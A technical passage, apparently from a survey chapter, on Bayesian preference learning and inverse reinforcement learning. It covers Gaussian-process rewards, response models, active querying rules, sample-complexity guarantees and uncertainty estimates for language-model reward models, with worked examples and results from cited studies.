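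Slips of this kind are equally likely whether they are disastrous or harmless. If a random action is equally likely to be any of the five, the best action has probability 0.84 and each of the others has probability 0.04. With β = 1, an exponential rule can match those frequencies only if each of the other actions has a long-run value lower than the best action's by ln(0.84/0.04), or about 3.0. A reward flexible enough to fit the data perfectly would therefore make every mistake equally bad.

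Choi and Kim's last experiment used 500 real trips by 10 San Francisco taxis on a network of 20,531 road segments. Each method predicted the drivers' individual turns and whole routes.

| Method | Turns correct | Share of route distance correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest path | 77.1% | 32.9% |
| Weights set by counting how often drivers used each feature | 83.8% | 43.4% |
| Maximum-entropy model, linear reward | 80.3% | 42.8% |
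| Boltzmann-rational model, linear reward | 85.0% | 46.9% |
| Boltzmann-rational model, composite features | 86.3% | 48.7% |

The last two rows share a response model and differ mainly in their features, and composite features improved route prediction by 1.8 points. The two linear methods used the same features with different response models, and their route prediction scores differ by 4.1 points. This suggests that the response model may well have mattered more than the shape of the reward for these drivers, but the evidence is only suggestive because the two methods were also fitted differently and the standard errors are about a point. Nobody knows the taxi drivers' true rewards, so the experiment could measure only prediction. The fitted reward favoured primary streets over highways, which Choi and Kim attribute to the trips being short, at 2.27 miles on average. A planner that applied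 the same reward to a 30-mile trip might avoid highways for no good reason.

A deep Gaussian process builds smooth features instead of logical ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) passes the original features through one set of GPs to get new features, and puts a GP reward on those. Its "binary world" example shows why this can help. Every cell contains a red or blue dot, and a cell's reward is +1 if its 3 × 3 neighbourhood has four blue dots, −1 if it has five, and 0 otherwise. The features are the colours of the nine dots. Changing one dot can flip the reward from +1 to −1, while two neighbourhoods that differ in eight dots can have the same reward. This pattern is a poor match for an ordinary kernel, which treats nearby inputs as similar.

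GPIRL and the deep GP both performed satisfactorily on the grid used for the demonstrations, but the deep GP performed significantly better on new grids. Its intermediate features had separated the cells by reward. Those features can take many forms, but the nine inputs, the number of layers and the maximum-entropy response model are fixed. Someone who knew that only the number of blue dots mattered could have supplied that count as an input and used an ordinary GP.

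### An unknown number of goals

All of these methods fit one reward to the whole dataset. If the demonstrations come from several people who want different things, that reward can be an average that suits none of them. A Dirichlet process mixture sorts the demonstrations into groups, each with its own reward, without fixing the number of groups in advance. Suppose it has sorted ten demonstrations into groups of six and four. With a concentration parameter of 1, the prior probability that the eleventh joins the larger group is 6/11, that it joins the smaller is 4/11, and that it starts a new one is 1/11. The algorithm then weights these probabilities by how well each group's reward explains the new demonstration.

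*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) tested this on three simulated drivers with different styles and three demonstrations each. The method found 3.1 to 3.3 groups on average. Its loss was 0.35, against 0.52 for fitting each demonstration separately. A competing method that needed a maximum number of groups set in advance had a loss of 4.53 when the maximum was the correct three, because it got stuck in poor solutions.

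The mixture does not fix the number of groups in advance, but it still assumes that each reward is a weighted sum of given features, that each demonstration follows a single reward throughout, and that everyone has the same reliability β. The last assumption can make the groups misleading. Only the product of β and the reward affects behaviour, so a careful person and a careless person with identical preferences look like people whose rewards differ in size. With enough data, the mixture would put them in separate groups.

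People with different rewards can also be hard to separate. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) correctly sorted all 20 paths from two simulated types of agent on a small objectworld. With three types, the method found the right number of groups but assigned many paths wrongly, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. One type was meant to favour blue objects, but the grid contained none, so in effect it only avoided red, and its behaviour overlapped with another type's. The method did no better (0.48) on a grid with all the relevant colours, because the paths still overlapped.

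Michini and How group individual steps instead of whole demonstrations. They explain each step as movement towards a subgoal, which is a single location with a fixed positive reward, and they don't limit the number of subgoals. In one test, the demonstrator visited four places on a 20 × 20 grid, ending at the starting point. The method found all four, while three methods that fit a single reward failed.

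A GP over locations would have failed as well. If staying put works reliably, an agent does at least as well by stopping at the most rewarding cell on the loop as by going round the loop, whatever shape the reward takes. The reward would also need to depend on which places the agent has already visited. Michini and How's method avoids this problem, but its subgoals can only be places that the demonstrator reached. If someone sets out for a shop and turns back halfway, the shop is not among the candidates. The method again assumes that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational in moving towards a subgoal, with a reliability chosen in advance.

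### Other response models, also fixed in advance

A GP reward can work with other response models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (Qiao and Beling, 2012) applies Chu and Ghahramani's probit model to differences in long-run value. It treats the chosen action as preferred to each alternative, so one choice among five actions becomes four comparisons.

In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, Levine and Koltun (2012) weaken the maximum-entropy model's assumption about planning. Their approximation considers only small changes to the demonstrated path, so the person needs to have chosen well only among similar paths. They give the example of a driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route overall. The approximation works with either a linear or a GP reward. It avoids the error of treating the choice of route as evidence about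 what the driver wants, but it also ignores whatever the route does reveal.

More recent work has mostly improved the computation. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) places a GP on the long-run values instead of the rewards. The reward is then an action's long-run value minus the discounted value of the best next action, so the algorithm doesn't have to solve the planning problem again for every candidate reward. The method also keeps the uncertainty that GPIRL discards, and it is the first Bayesian method to learn from raw pixels, which it does in two Atari games. It uses the same Boltzmann-rational response model that Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning has used since 2007.

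## Choosing which comparisons to ask for, and how many are needed

The modeller can choose each comparison, whereas the person giving demonstrations largely decides which situations the data cover. The choice matters because each answer carries at most one bit of information and people tire of answering. In active querying, the modeller refits the model after each answer and uses it to pick the next pair.

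### The most informative question

A common rule is to ask the question whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the reward. Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy, written H. If q is the answer to the next question, the expected reduction is

gain = H(r) − E[H(r | q)]

where every term also takes the earlier answers into account. Computing this directly would mean refitting the model for both possible answers to every candidate pair. Fortunately, the joint entropy of r and q equals both H(q) + E[H(r | q)] and H(r) + E[H(q | r)]. Setting these equal and rearranging gives

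gain = H(q) − E[H(q | r)]

The first term is the model's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the reward exactly, which is the noise in the person's choice. Bıyık and colleagues applied this rule to GP rewards. With a probit response model, and a posterior in which the reward gap between the two options has mean m and variance V, it becomes

gain = h(Φ(m / √(2σ² + V))) − E[h(Φ((m + √V z) / √2σ))]

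where z is a standard normal variable and h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer.

In the example of the three routes home, with 2σ² = 1, the answer to "x or y?" is a 50-50 guess before the person has made any choice, so the first term is 1 bit. Given the reward, the person chooses x with probability Φ(d). Since d has a standard normal prior, Φ(d) is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The average of h over that range is 1/(2 ln 2) = 0.72, so the answer gives 0.28 bits of information about the reward on average.

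Once the person has chosen x over y, the candidates for the next question are as follows (using the Laplace approximation):

| Next question | Chance that the first route wins | Gain in bits, noise variance 1 | Gain in bits, noise variance 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x or y | 65% | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| z or y | 63% | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| x or z | 52% | 0.14 | 0.83 |

With a noise variance of 1, the closest comparison, x against z, is the worst one to ask for. Those routes are so alike that the difference in their rewards is probably small compared with the noise, so the answer would be nearly random whatever the reward is. The rule selects z against y, where the difference could still be large.

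The second term needs an integral for every candidate pair, but h(Φ(t)) is close to exp(−t²/(π ln 2)), which gives the approximation

E[H(q | r)] ≈ √(c / (c + V)) × exp(−m² / (2(c + V))), where c = π ln(2) σ²

Bıyık and colleagues print the formula with c at half its correct value. That amounts to assuming half as much noise in the second term as in the rest of the model, so anyone reusing the formula should double c.

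### How the assumed noise steers the questions

The second term comes from the response model. The last column of the table uses the same posterior with a noise variance of 0.01, which makes the second term small and moves x against z from the worst question to the best. Two modellers who agree about the reward can therefore choose different questions if they disagree about the noise.

*Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (Zhang, Dao and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. In the study, 13 people each made 40 comparisons between game controller vibrations with four adjustable features. After each choice, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and the model converted the rating into a noise standard deviation, from 9 for "very unsure" to 0.01 for "very sure". But a person's confidence isn't known before they are asked, so the query rule used one fixed noise level for every pair.

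Suppose the fixed level is 1 and the question compares two vibrations that the person can barely feel. With m = 0 and V = 1, the rule scores the question at 0.28 bits. If the person is in fact very unsure, the answer provides about 0.006 bits. The rule could select many questions about faint vibrations before the model's uncertainty about them fell enough that it chose other questions.

The rule also avoids questions that might expose a wrong link function. The information gained from a question can't exceed the entropy of its predicted answer. If the worse option has a predicted 1 in 400 chance of winning, as it does under Bradley-Terry at a lead of 6, the gain is at most 0.025 bits. But the logistic and probit curves differ most on easy questions like this, and careless answers to them are the easiest to spot. A modeller who asks only informative questions will have little data for checking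 the response model, and should probably add some easy questions and some repeats.

Choosing data by information gain can also go wrong when the hypothesis class is misspecified, a problem Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) studied in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to the parabola y = x², with x between −1 and 1, the most informative points are at the two ends. Data from the ends give a flat line at height 1, whereas evenly spread data give one at height 1/3. Averaged over the whole range, the squared error of the line fitted to the ends is six times as large.

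Sloman and colleagues found that this bias grew with the degree of misspecification and shrank when the model assumed more noise. Their simulated preference-learning experiment followed the same pattern. A flexible reward would fix the parabola, but not an error in the response model. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) simulated people whose utilities were weighted sums of 4, 8 or 16 features. A Bayesian active method did best when the noise affected only the answers, but it didn't reliably improve on random questions when the weights varied from one question to the next. Varying weights make answers noisier for pairs that differ more, which a constant-noise model does not account for.

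Some newer rules try to allow for misspecification. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) chooses questions by their worst-case information gain when the true process may differ from the model by a limited amount. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the likelihood with a more robust loss function, and reports results about as good as the standard rule's when the model is right and usually better when it's wrong. The modeller still has to choose the size of the allowed difference in advance for the first method, and the loss function for the second.

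### Fifteen questions about mini-golf

Bıyık and colleagues tested active querying with ten people in the mini-golf study. The reward had two features, speed and angle. Each person answered 50 questions in shuffled order: 15 chosen by the information-gain rule for a GP, 15 chosen by a similar rule for a linear reward, 15 random ones for a second GP, and 5 random ones for testing. The robot then played the best shot according to each of the three fitted rewards, and the person rated each shot from 1 to 9.

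| Model and questions | Test answers predicted correctly | Rating of the robot's best shot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GP, active | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| Linear, active | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |
| GP, random | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |

The active GP's advantage over each of the others was statistically significant on both measures. But the accuracy figures come from only 50 answers, 5 test questions for each of 10 people, so 0.74 means 37 correct and 0.62 means 31. The ratings are more convincing because the differences are larger and because the aim was a good shot.

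The two GPs differed only in their questions, so comparing them is a fair test of active querying. The comparison with the linear reward is harder to interpret. The linear model also chose its own questions, and it explored only the edges of the robot's range, much like the straight line and the parabola. The study had no linear model with random questions, so we can't tell how much of the linear model's low accuracy came from the shape of its reward and how much from its questions. Its low rating is easier to explain, because a linear reward would have sent the ball towards a corner whatever the questions were.

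People had scored the targets beforehand, so they were following an explicit rule of their own. This made them unlikely to behave in ways that a probit model can't describe, so the results provide little evidence about how active querying would work with less settled preferences.

In simulations with two and four features and up to 200 questions, the GP again learned faster from active questions than from random ones. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster than the GP, though the GP eventually caught up. Bıyık and colleagues warn that the apparent benefit of active questions depends on the test set. Most randomly generated robot movements are uninteresting, and on a test set full of them, random questions can look as good as active ones or better.

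### Asking only about what might be best

The information-gain rule values everything it could learn about the reward, including how bad the bad options are. Someone who only wants to find the best option can use the knowledge gradient, which asks how much the highest posterior mean should rise after the next answer:

KG(a, b) = P(a wins) × max E[r(x) | a wins] + P(b wins) × max E[r(x) | b wins] − max E[r(x)]

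where each maximum is over all options x. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, found an exact formula for it, given a GP and a probit response model. The formula shifts each posterior mean in the same way as the exact calculation for the three routes did.

For the three routes, after the person chooses x over y, the knowledge gradient is 0.01 for asking about x and y again, 0.06 for z and y, and 0.11 for x and z. The knowledge-gradient rule therefore picks x and z, the question that the information-gain rule ranked lowest. Route y is probably the worst of the three, so learning exactly how bad it is would rarely change which route the person takes home.

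Wu and Gardner tested the rule on six standard functions with two to seven inputs, asking 100 questions after a small initial set. The rule outperformed nearly all the alternatives, whether 10% or 30% of comparisons among the very best options came out wrong. The simulated answers followed a probit model, so the response model had the right form.

In one case study, the rule assumed noisy answers although the simulated answers had no noise, so it avoided comparing options that were close together. A rival rule that assumes noiseless answers concentrated its questions around the estimated best option and ended slightly closer to the true optimum, with a gap of 0.0182 compared with 0.0191. The wrong assumption did negligible harm here, but it again changed which comparisons the rule chose.

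Modellers can target other quantities in the same way. In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026), clinicians compare pairs of patient outcomes, and the rule chooses pairs that are informative about a treatment effect rather than about the clinicians' preferences as a whole.

### The price of flexibility

Good questions can make better use of a small budget, but a flexible reward still needs more data than a linear one. The standard result comes from nonparametric regression, where the data are noisy measurements of the function itself. With n measurements, d inputs and a function of smoothness β (roughly, the number of well-behaved derivatives it has), the best achievable squared error in the worst case shrinks in proportion to

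n^(−2β/(2β+d))

One way to derive this rate is to divide the input space into cells of width w and fit a simple curve in each. The curve differs from the true function by about w^β, which adds about w^(2β) to the squared error. Each cell contains about nw^d measurements, so noise adds about 1/(nw^d). Widening the cells increases the first error and reduces the second. The best width makes them equal, at w = n^(−1/(2β+d)), which gives the rate above.

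With β = 2, the amount of extra data needed depends heavily on the number of inputs:

| Inputs | Squared error shrinks as | Data needed to halve it | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | n^(−2/3) | 2.8 times as much | 32 times |
| 4 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | 100 times |
| 10 | n^(−2/7) | 11 times | 3,200 times |
| 20 | n^(−1/6) | 64 times | 1,000,000 times |

A correctly specified linear model needs only twice the data to halve its squared error, however many inputs it has. But if the true reward is curved, a linear model's error eventually stops shrinking, so a flexible model is worth using only with enough data to get past that point. A flexible model can handle the two inputs in the golf example, but with 20 inputs the modeller needs some further structure, such as a reward that depends on only a few of them.

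The table describes the worst case over all functions of that smoothness. A particular reward may be much easier to learn, and a kernel with learned feature weights can take advantage of that when most of the inputs are irrelevant. Neural networks can't beat the worst-case rate either. According to *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects* (2026), earlier work had shown that deep networks reach the best possible rate for nonparametric regression under certain smoothness assumptions.

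### A guarantee for deep reward networks

Comparisons contain less information than direct measurements. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, the squared error of a network trained on N comparisons shrinks at least as fast as N^(−β/(d+2β)), where d is the number of inputs and β is the smoothness of the true reward function. This exponent is half the standard one for direct measurements. With β = 2, halving the bound takes 8 times as much data for 2 inputs and 4,096 times as much for 20. Because this is an upper bound on the error, the network may need less data.

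Luo and colleagues then bound the regret, which is the reward lost on average by choosing the option with the highest estimated reward. An inaccurate estimate can still pick the right option if that option is well ahead. Their margin condition expresses this by limiting how often there are close calls. In a randomly drawn situation, the probability that the best option would beat a given rival with a chance of at most ½ + t must be no more than

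c × t^(α/(1−α))

where c is a constant and α is between 0 and 1. At α = ½ the limit is proportional to t, so halving t halves the permitted share of close calls. As α approaches 1, close calls all but disappear. The regret is then at most proportional to the squared error raised to the power 1/(3−2α). For two inputs and β = 2, halving the bound on regret takes 512 times the data without a margin condition, 64 times with α = ½, and nearly 8 times as α approaches 1.

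The guarantee also requires comparisons that connect all the options well. If hardly any comparisons involve a particular option, the bound becomes useless. The modeller must also know the function linking rewards to answers, which can be logistic, probit or one of several others with similar properties.

Clear preferences make it harder to estimate the size of a reward difference, a problem the margin condition doesn't capture. When one option's reward is 10 higher than another's, the lower-reward option wins about once in 22,000 comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, so a dataset of ordinary size can hardly distinguish a difference of 10 from one of 15. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that the number of comparisons needed to fit a Bradley-Terry reward can grow exponentially with the largest reward. Luo and colleagues' bound contains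 a constant that grows in this way. A dataset may therefore be large enough to identify the best option easily but far too small to estimate how much better it is.

### Near-optimal bounds for kernel models

A learner that chooses its own questions can avoid much of this inefficiency by gradually dropping the lopsided ones. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that, in each round, repeatedly asks about the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, then discards every option that is very unlikely to be the best. The surviving options have increasingly similar rewards, so the answers come from the steep middle part of the logistic curve, where they carry the most information about the reward.

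Regret here is a total over T questions, where each question adds the amount by which the best option's chance of beating the options shown exceeds one half. Kayal and colleagues proved that this regret grows no faster than √(Γ(T)T), ignoring logarithmic factors. Γ(T) is the maximum information gain, the most that T questions could reveal about the reward under the given kernel. An earlier bound was Γ(T)κ²√T, where κ is one over the slope of the logistic curve at the largest difference in reward. If rewards range from −5 to 5, κ can exceed 22,000.

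The number of questions needed depends largely on the kernel. Let ε be the permitted shortfall, so that the true best option would beat the chosen one at most ½ + ε of the time. For a squared exponential kernel, the number of questions grows as 1/ε² apart from logarithmic factors, so halving ε takes about 4 times as many. A Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions, needs about 1/ε^(2+d/ν) questions, where d is the number of inputs and ν sets the smoothness. With ν = 2.5, halving ε takes about 7 times as many questions for 2 inputs and 1,024 times as many for 20. The squared exponential kernel appears to need far fewer questions only because it assumes an extremely smooth reward, the same assumption that hid the fan's rattle at speed 5.

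These numbers match, apart from logarithmic factors, the known minimum for learners that observe noisy rewards directly. Kayal and colleagues conclude that comparisons are about as efficient as scores for finding a near-best option. They also use the match to argue that their bound is tight, but only informally, because the minimum was proved for normal noise, whereas the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to Gumbel noise. In a test with 275 restaurants and Yelp users' ratings as the true rewards, the algorithm had lower regret than the method behind the earlier bound.

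Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, extended such guarantees to general classes of reward functions, including neural networks. ("Bandit" is the standard name for a problem in which a learner must choose well while still learning.) Their algorithm, GINOP, picks the pair with the highest total of two estimated rewards plus the uncertainty about the gap between them. Its regret is at most about

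√(T × log N × D) + κ × log N × D²

where N measures the size of the reward class and D is a version of the eluder dimension. D is the length of the longest sequence of questions in which each answer could still be a surprise after all the earlier ones. The constant κ multiplies only the second term, which hardly grows with T. Ben Yahmed and colleagues therefore conclude, like Kayal and colleagues, that comparisons can be as efficient as direct observations of reward.

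That applies only to very long experiments. For a linear reward with 10 features, log N and D are both roughly 10. If rewards range from −5 to 5, the second term is about 22 million, and the first doesn't overtake it until T reaches nearly 5 trillion questions (ignoring constants and logarithms). The bound is probably very pessimistic, since GINOP performed well against competing methods in simulations of 2,000 rounds, but it isn't useful for planning a study with 40 questions per person. For kernel rewards, the paper's values of N and D give a first term of about Γ(T)√T, which is weaker than Kayal and colleagues' result by a factor of √Γ(T).

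All three guarantees assume a known link. Kayal and colleagues assume the logistic function and a known kernel, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues assume the Bradley-Terry model and leave other response models to future work. The bounds do not cover methods that estimate the link, and they limit only the error from asking too few questions. If the assumed link is wrong, a modeller could collect 64 times as much data, as the rate for 20 inputs requires, and the error caused by the link would remain.

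## Handling large datasets and language-model rewards

Collecting 64 times as much data helps only if a computer can fit the model to it. The methods described earlier for fitting a GP to comparisons use the matrix K, which holds a kernel value for every pair of options. With n distinct options, K has n² entries, and inverting it takes about n³ operations. For 100,000 options, that means 10^15 operations and, at 8 bytes per entry, 80 GB of memory to store K. Fitting the model repeats this work many times to find the best rewards and length scale.

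That is not a problem when many people compare the same few items, but it is for text, because nearly every text is new. The largest training set in *RewardUQ* (2026), a test of chatbot reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, has about 273,000 pairs of answers. If all those answers are different, K would take up 2.4 terabytes.

### Inducing points and random batches

Levine and colleagues kept GPIRL affordable by giving free rewards only to a limited set of inducing points. Simpson and Gurevych (2018), in *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning*, did the same for comparisons. They group the options into M clusters by their features and use the cluster centres as inducing points. As in GPIRL, the GP fills in the reward of any other option x:

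r̂(x) = a(x) û, where a(x) = k(x, centres) K(centres, centres)⁻¹

and û holds the estimated rewards at the centres. The algorithm, stochastic variational inference, looks for the normal distribution over those M rewards, with mean û and covariance S, that best approximates the posterior. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a random batch of comparisons, for example 200.
2. Replace the probit likelihood of those answers with a normal one that resembles it near the current estimate.
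3. Work out the û and S that would follow if the whole dataset looked like the batch. With 16,398 comparisons in total, each answer in a batch of 200 counts 82 times.
4. Move û and S part of the way towards those values, in steps that get smaller over time.

With 500 inducing points and batches of 200, a round takes about 200 million operations and 3 MB of memory, whatever the size of the dataset.

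The approximation changes the error bars as well as the estimates. The variance of the reward at x becomes

k(x, x) − a(x) k(centres, x) + a(x) S a(x)ᵀ

Answers can shrink only the last term. Suppose the inducing points for the fan that rattles at speed 5 are speeds 4 and 6. With a length scale of half a setting, the standard deviation at speed 5 stays at or above 0.98, however many answers about speed 5 are collected. With a length scale of 5 settings, it can fall to 0.03, although the model cannot represent the rattle. Inducing points can therefore leave error bars far too wide or far too narrow, depending on the kernel.

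The normal approximation also discards the skew of the exact posterior. Variational methods tend to understate uncertainty, because they penalise a distribution heavily for giving probability to rewards that the posterior rules out and only lightly for missing rewards that it allows. With M fixed, the estimated reward is a weighted sum of M kernel curves, so strictly speaking the model is parametric again, with 500 weights instead of the two in the golf example.

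### Convincing arguments and favourite sushi

Simpson and Gurevych tested the method on 1,052 arguments from online debates, covering both sides of 16 topics. Crowd workers had judged which of two arguments was more convincing. The GP received 32,310 features of each argument, including word counts, punctuation and an average of word vectors. Each test held out one side of one topic and trained on the other 31 sides. The table shows the share of held-out comparisons each method predicted correctly after training on cleaned answers (11,642 pairs) or raw ones (about 17,000).

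| Method | Trained on cleaned answers | Trained on raw answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SVM | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Neural network (LSTM) | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| GP reward | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| GP classifier on pairs, no reward | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The GP reward did no better than the SVM on cleaned answers, but on raw answers it lost only 2 points, while the SVM lost 9. Crowd workers contradict each other, and a reward with a noisy response model can treat as noise the contradictions that make a plain classifier less accurate. The features mattered about as much as the method. With word vectors alone, the same GP scored 0.71 on cleaned answers.

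The evidence that the GP's probabilities reflect uncertainty better than the SVM's is weaker than it looks. Simpson and Gurevych base this conclusion on the mean entropy of the predictions, which they report as 0.129 for the GP when it was right and 2.443 when it was wrong, against 0.188 and 1.583 for the SVM. But the entropy of a yes-or-no prediction can't exceed 1 bit, so the figures are probably the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, which is always higher for wrong predictions. If so, the GP's wrong predictions were more confident than the SVM's.

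One reward for a whole crowd ignores differences in taste. Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, therefore model the reward of item x for person j as

r(x, j) = t(x) + w₁(j) v₁(x) + w₂(j) v₂(x) + …

Here t is a consensus, each v is a taste that some people share, and each w measures how strongly person j shares it. All of these functions have GP priors. In a test with 5,000 people, 100 kinds of sushi and 10 training comparisons per person, this model predicted 76% of new choices. A single reward for everyone predicted 65%, and a separate GP for each person predicted 75%, so most of the gain came from letting people differ at all.

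On the argument data, with 1,442 workers, the crowd model predicted the consensus with 79% accuracy, compared with 75% for a method that treats every disagreement as a mistake. Its probabilities were about as good as those from a single GP reward, with a log loss of 0.52 against 0.51. Inducing points reduced accuracy only a little in these tests. With 10 kinds of sushi and 100 people, Simpson and Gurevych found almost no difference between the crowd model with and without them, though with so few items there was little to approximate. On the argument data, accuracy on the training set levelled off as they added inducing points, while the running time kept climbing, and they judged the loss of accuracy fairly small.

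### Updating after every answer

Refitting the whole model after every answer, as active querying requires, is slow. Ryzhov (2026), in *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning*, studies a method that never refits. It computes the exact mean and covariance after one answer, pretends that the posterior is a GP with that mean and covariance, and uses this as the prior for the next answer. When the person chooses a over b, the update is

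μ′(x) = μ(x) + (h / v) κ(x)

Σ′(x, x′) = Σ(x, x′) − (h(h + t) / v²) κ(x) κ(x′)

where κ(x) = Σ(x, a) − Σ(x, b), v² is the variance of the gap between a and b plus the noise variance 2σ², t = [μ(a) − μ(b)] / v, and h = φ(t)/Φ(t).

For the three routes home, the first update reproduces the exact means found earlier. If the person then chooses z over y, the method puts x ahead of y by 0.820 and z ahead of y by 0.901, compared with exact values of 0.818 and 0.899. With the two answers in the opposite order, the method gives 0.819 and 0.903. The exact posterior doesn't depend on the order, so Σ is no longer a true posterior covariance, though the error here is tiny.

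The errors could still build up over thousands of answers. Ryzhov shows that this drift depends on how far apart the compared options are, and controls it by sometimes replacing the planned question with one about a closer pair on the line between the two options. With questions chosen this way, the estimated best option provably approaches the true one, though the guaranteed rate is slower than for direct measurements of the reward. The guarantee doesn't cover a dataset whose questions someone else chose. The method also doesn't remove the memory problem for a fixed list of options. With 100,000 options, an update takes about 10^10 operations instead of 10^15, but the covariance matrix still takes up 80 GB.

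By the same formula, an unexpected answer shrinks the error bars much more than an expected one. If the model gave the answer a chance of 1 in 740 (t = −3), the update removes 93% of the variance of the noisy gap, while the expected answer would have removed 1%. A probit model treats an unexpected answer as strong evidence, so if the person pressed the wrong button, the model ends up further from the truth and more certain.

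### The embedding as hypothesis class

Applying a GP directly to text requires a kernel that measures how similar two texts are. Counting shared words isn't enough, since adding "not" to a sentence changes one word and reverses the meaning. Having many features is also a problem. If two texts differ by one length scale in each of 300 features, a squared exponential kernel gives their rewards a correlation of about 10^−65, so the model learns nothing about one from the other. Simpson and Gurevych (2019) had to make the usual length scales about 3,600 times longer. They chose that factor by accuracy on the training set, which doesn't guarantee sensible error bars.

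Reward models for chatbots use a learned embedding instead. A pretrained language model reads the prompt and the answer and produces a vector z of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and a small "head" turns z into a reward. The simplest Bayesian head is linear:

r = θᵀz, with prior θ ~ N(0, I/λ)

This model is a GP with the linear kernel zᵀz′/λ, so it needs only a matrix with one row and one column per embedding dimension, regardless of the number of answers. A GP head with a squared exponential kernel would allow the reward to be a nonlinear function of the embedding, but its input would still be the same embedding.

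The embedding therefore decides which rewards are possible. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, state this openly in their theory, which assumes a known embedding and a true reward that is some function of it. If the embedding gives a correct proof and a copy with one wrong sign nearly the same vector, a smooth head must give them nearly the same reward. A linear head's uncertainty about the difference is

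√((z − z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ (z − z′))

where H⁻¹ is the posterior covariance of θ. This goes to zero as the two vectors coincide, so the error bar is smallest exactly where the embedding has missed the distinction.

The Laplace approximation gives H as λI plus a sum over comparisons of p(1 − p)(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the winner's and loser's embeddings and p is the predicted chance of the recorded choice. Some implementations, including the one in *RewardUQ*, drop the factor p(1 − p) to update H with less computation. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, dropping it treats every comparison as at least four times as informative as it was. With plenty of data, the standard deviations are at most half as large as they should be.

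### Ensembles and adapters

The most common way to get error bars for a language-model reward is to train an ensemble of reward models that differ only in their random starting points, and take the standard deviation of their scores. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten models on the same data with the same settings, and their scores for one answer about who created Superman varied widely.

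Part of the spread in different models' scores for the same answer can be harmless. Comparisons don't determine where zero lies, so two models can agree about every choice even if one scores an answer 2 and the other scores it 7. *RewardUQ* adds a training penalty that keeps rewards centred on zero, and warns that people often overlook this step. The spread in the score difference between two answers is a safer measure of how much the models disagree.

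Banerjee and colleagues use the ensemble's variance to limit how far training moves a chatbot towards answers whose high scores are uncertain. In a simulation with three options, training on the estimated rewards alone left the policy worse than its starting point 39% of the time. Taking the variance into account reduced this to 0.15%. Their analysis assumes that each estimated reward equals the true one plus random noise with an average of zero. If all ten models share a wrong response model, their errors are in the same direction, and their estimates can be close to each other but wrong.

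Training ten full models takes a lot of compute, so modellers often train adapters, which are small matrices added to the frozen weights of a language model. For a weight matrix with 4,000 rows and columns, a rank-16 adapter has 128,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. Modellers can build an ensemble from several adapters on one shared model. They can also train a single adapter and apply the Laplace approximation, which treats its weights as normally distributed around the fitted values. According to *RewardUQ*, Yang and colleagues took this second approach in 2024. Because an adapter changes the embedding, either method captures some uncertainty about the features, which a Bayesian head on a frozen embedding cannot. The Laplace approximation covers only weights near one solution, whereas separately trained adapters may reach quite different solutions.

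### Showing the model examples of a preference

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, avoid retraining altogether. Their reward model reads N example comparisons along with the new pair of answers and infers what the examples have in common. For each answer it produces a utility u and a confidence score s. The probability of preferring the first answer then gets a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. Its mean is the Bradley-Terry probability for utilities u₁ and u₂, and its concentration is

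τ = 1 + softplus(s₁) + softplus(s₂)

where softplus(s) = ln(1 + exp(s)). A larger τ means a narrower distribution. Training rewards a distribution that favours the recorded choice and penalises it for straying from a uniform prior, with a penalty weight of λ/N.

Hong and colleagues prove that the loss for a single comparison is lowest when the concentration τ is 2 + N/λ, which is 82 for N = 8 examples and λ = 0.1. A pair on which people disagree has a different optimal mean but the same optimal concentration, as if 80 people had compared that pair. A perfectly trained model would therefore be equally confident about every pair, whether its training data contained thousands of similar answers or hardly any. A real network won't reach this optimum exactly, but τ depends heavily on a setting that the modeller chose, so it is a poor measure of missing data.

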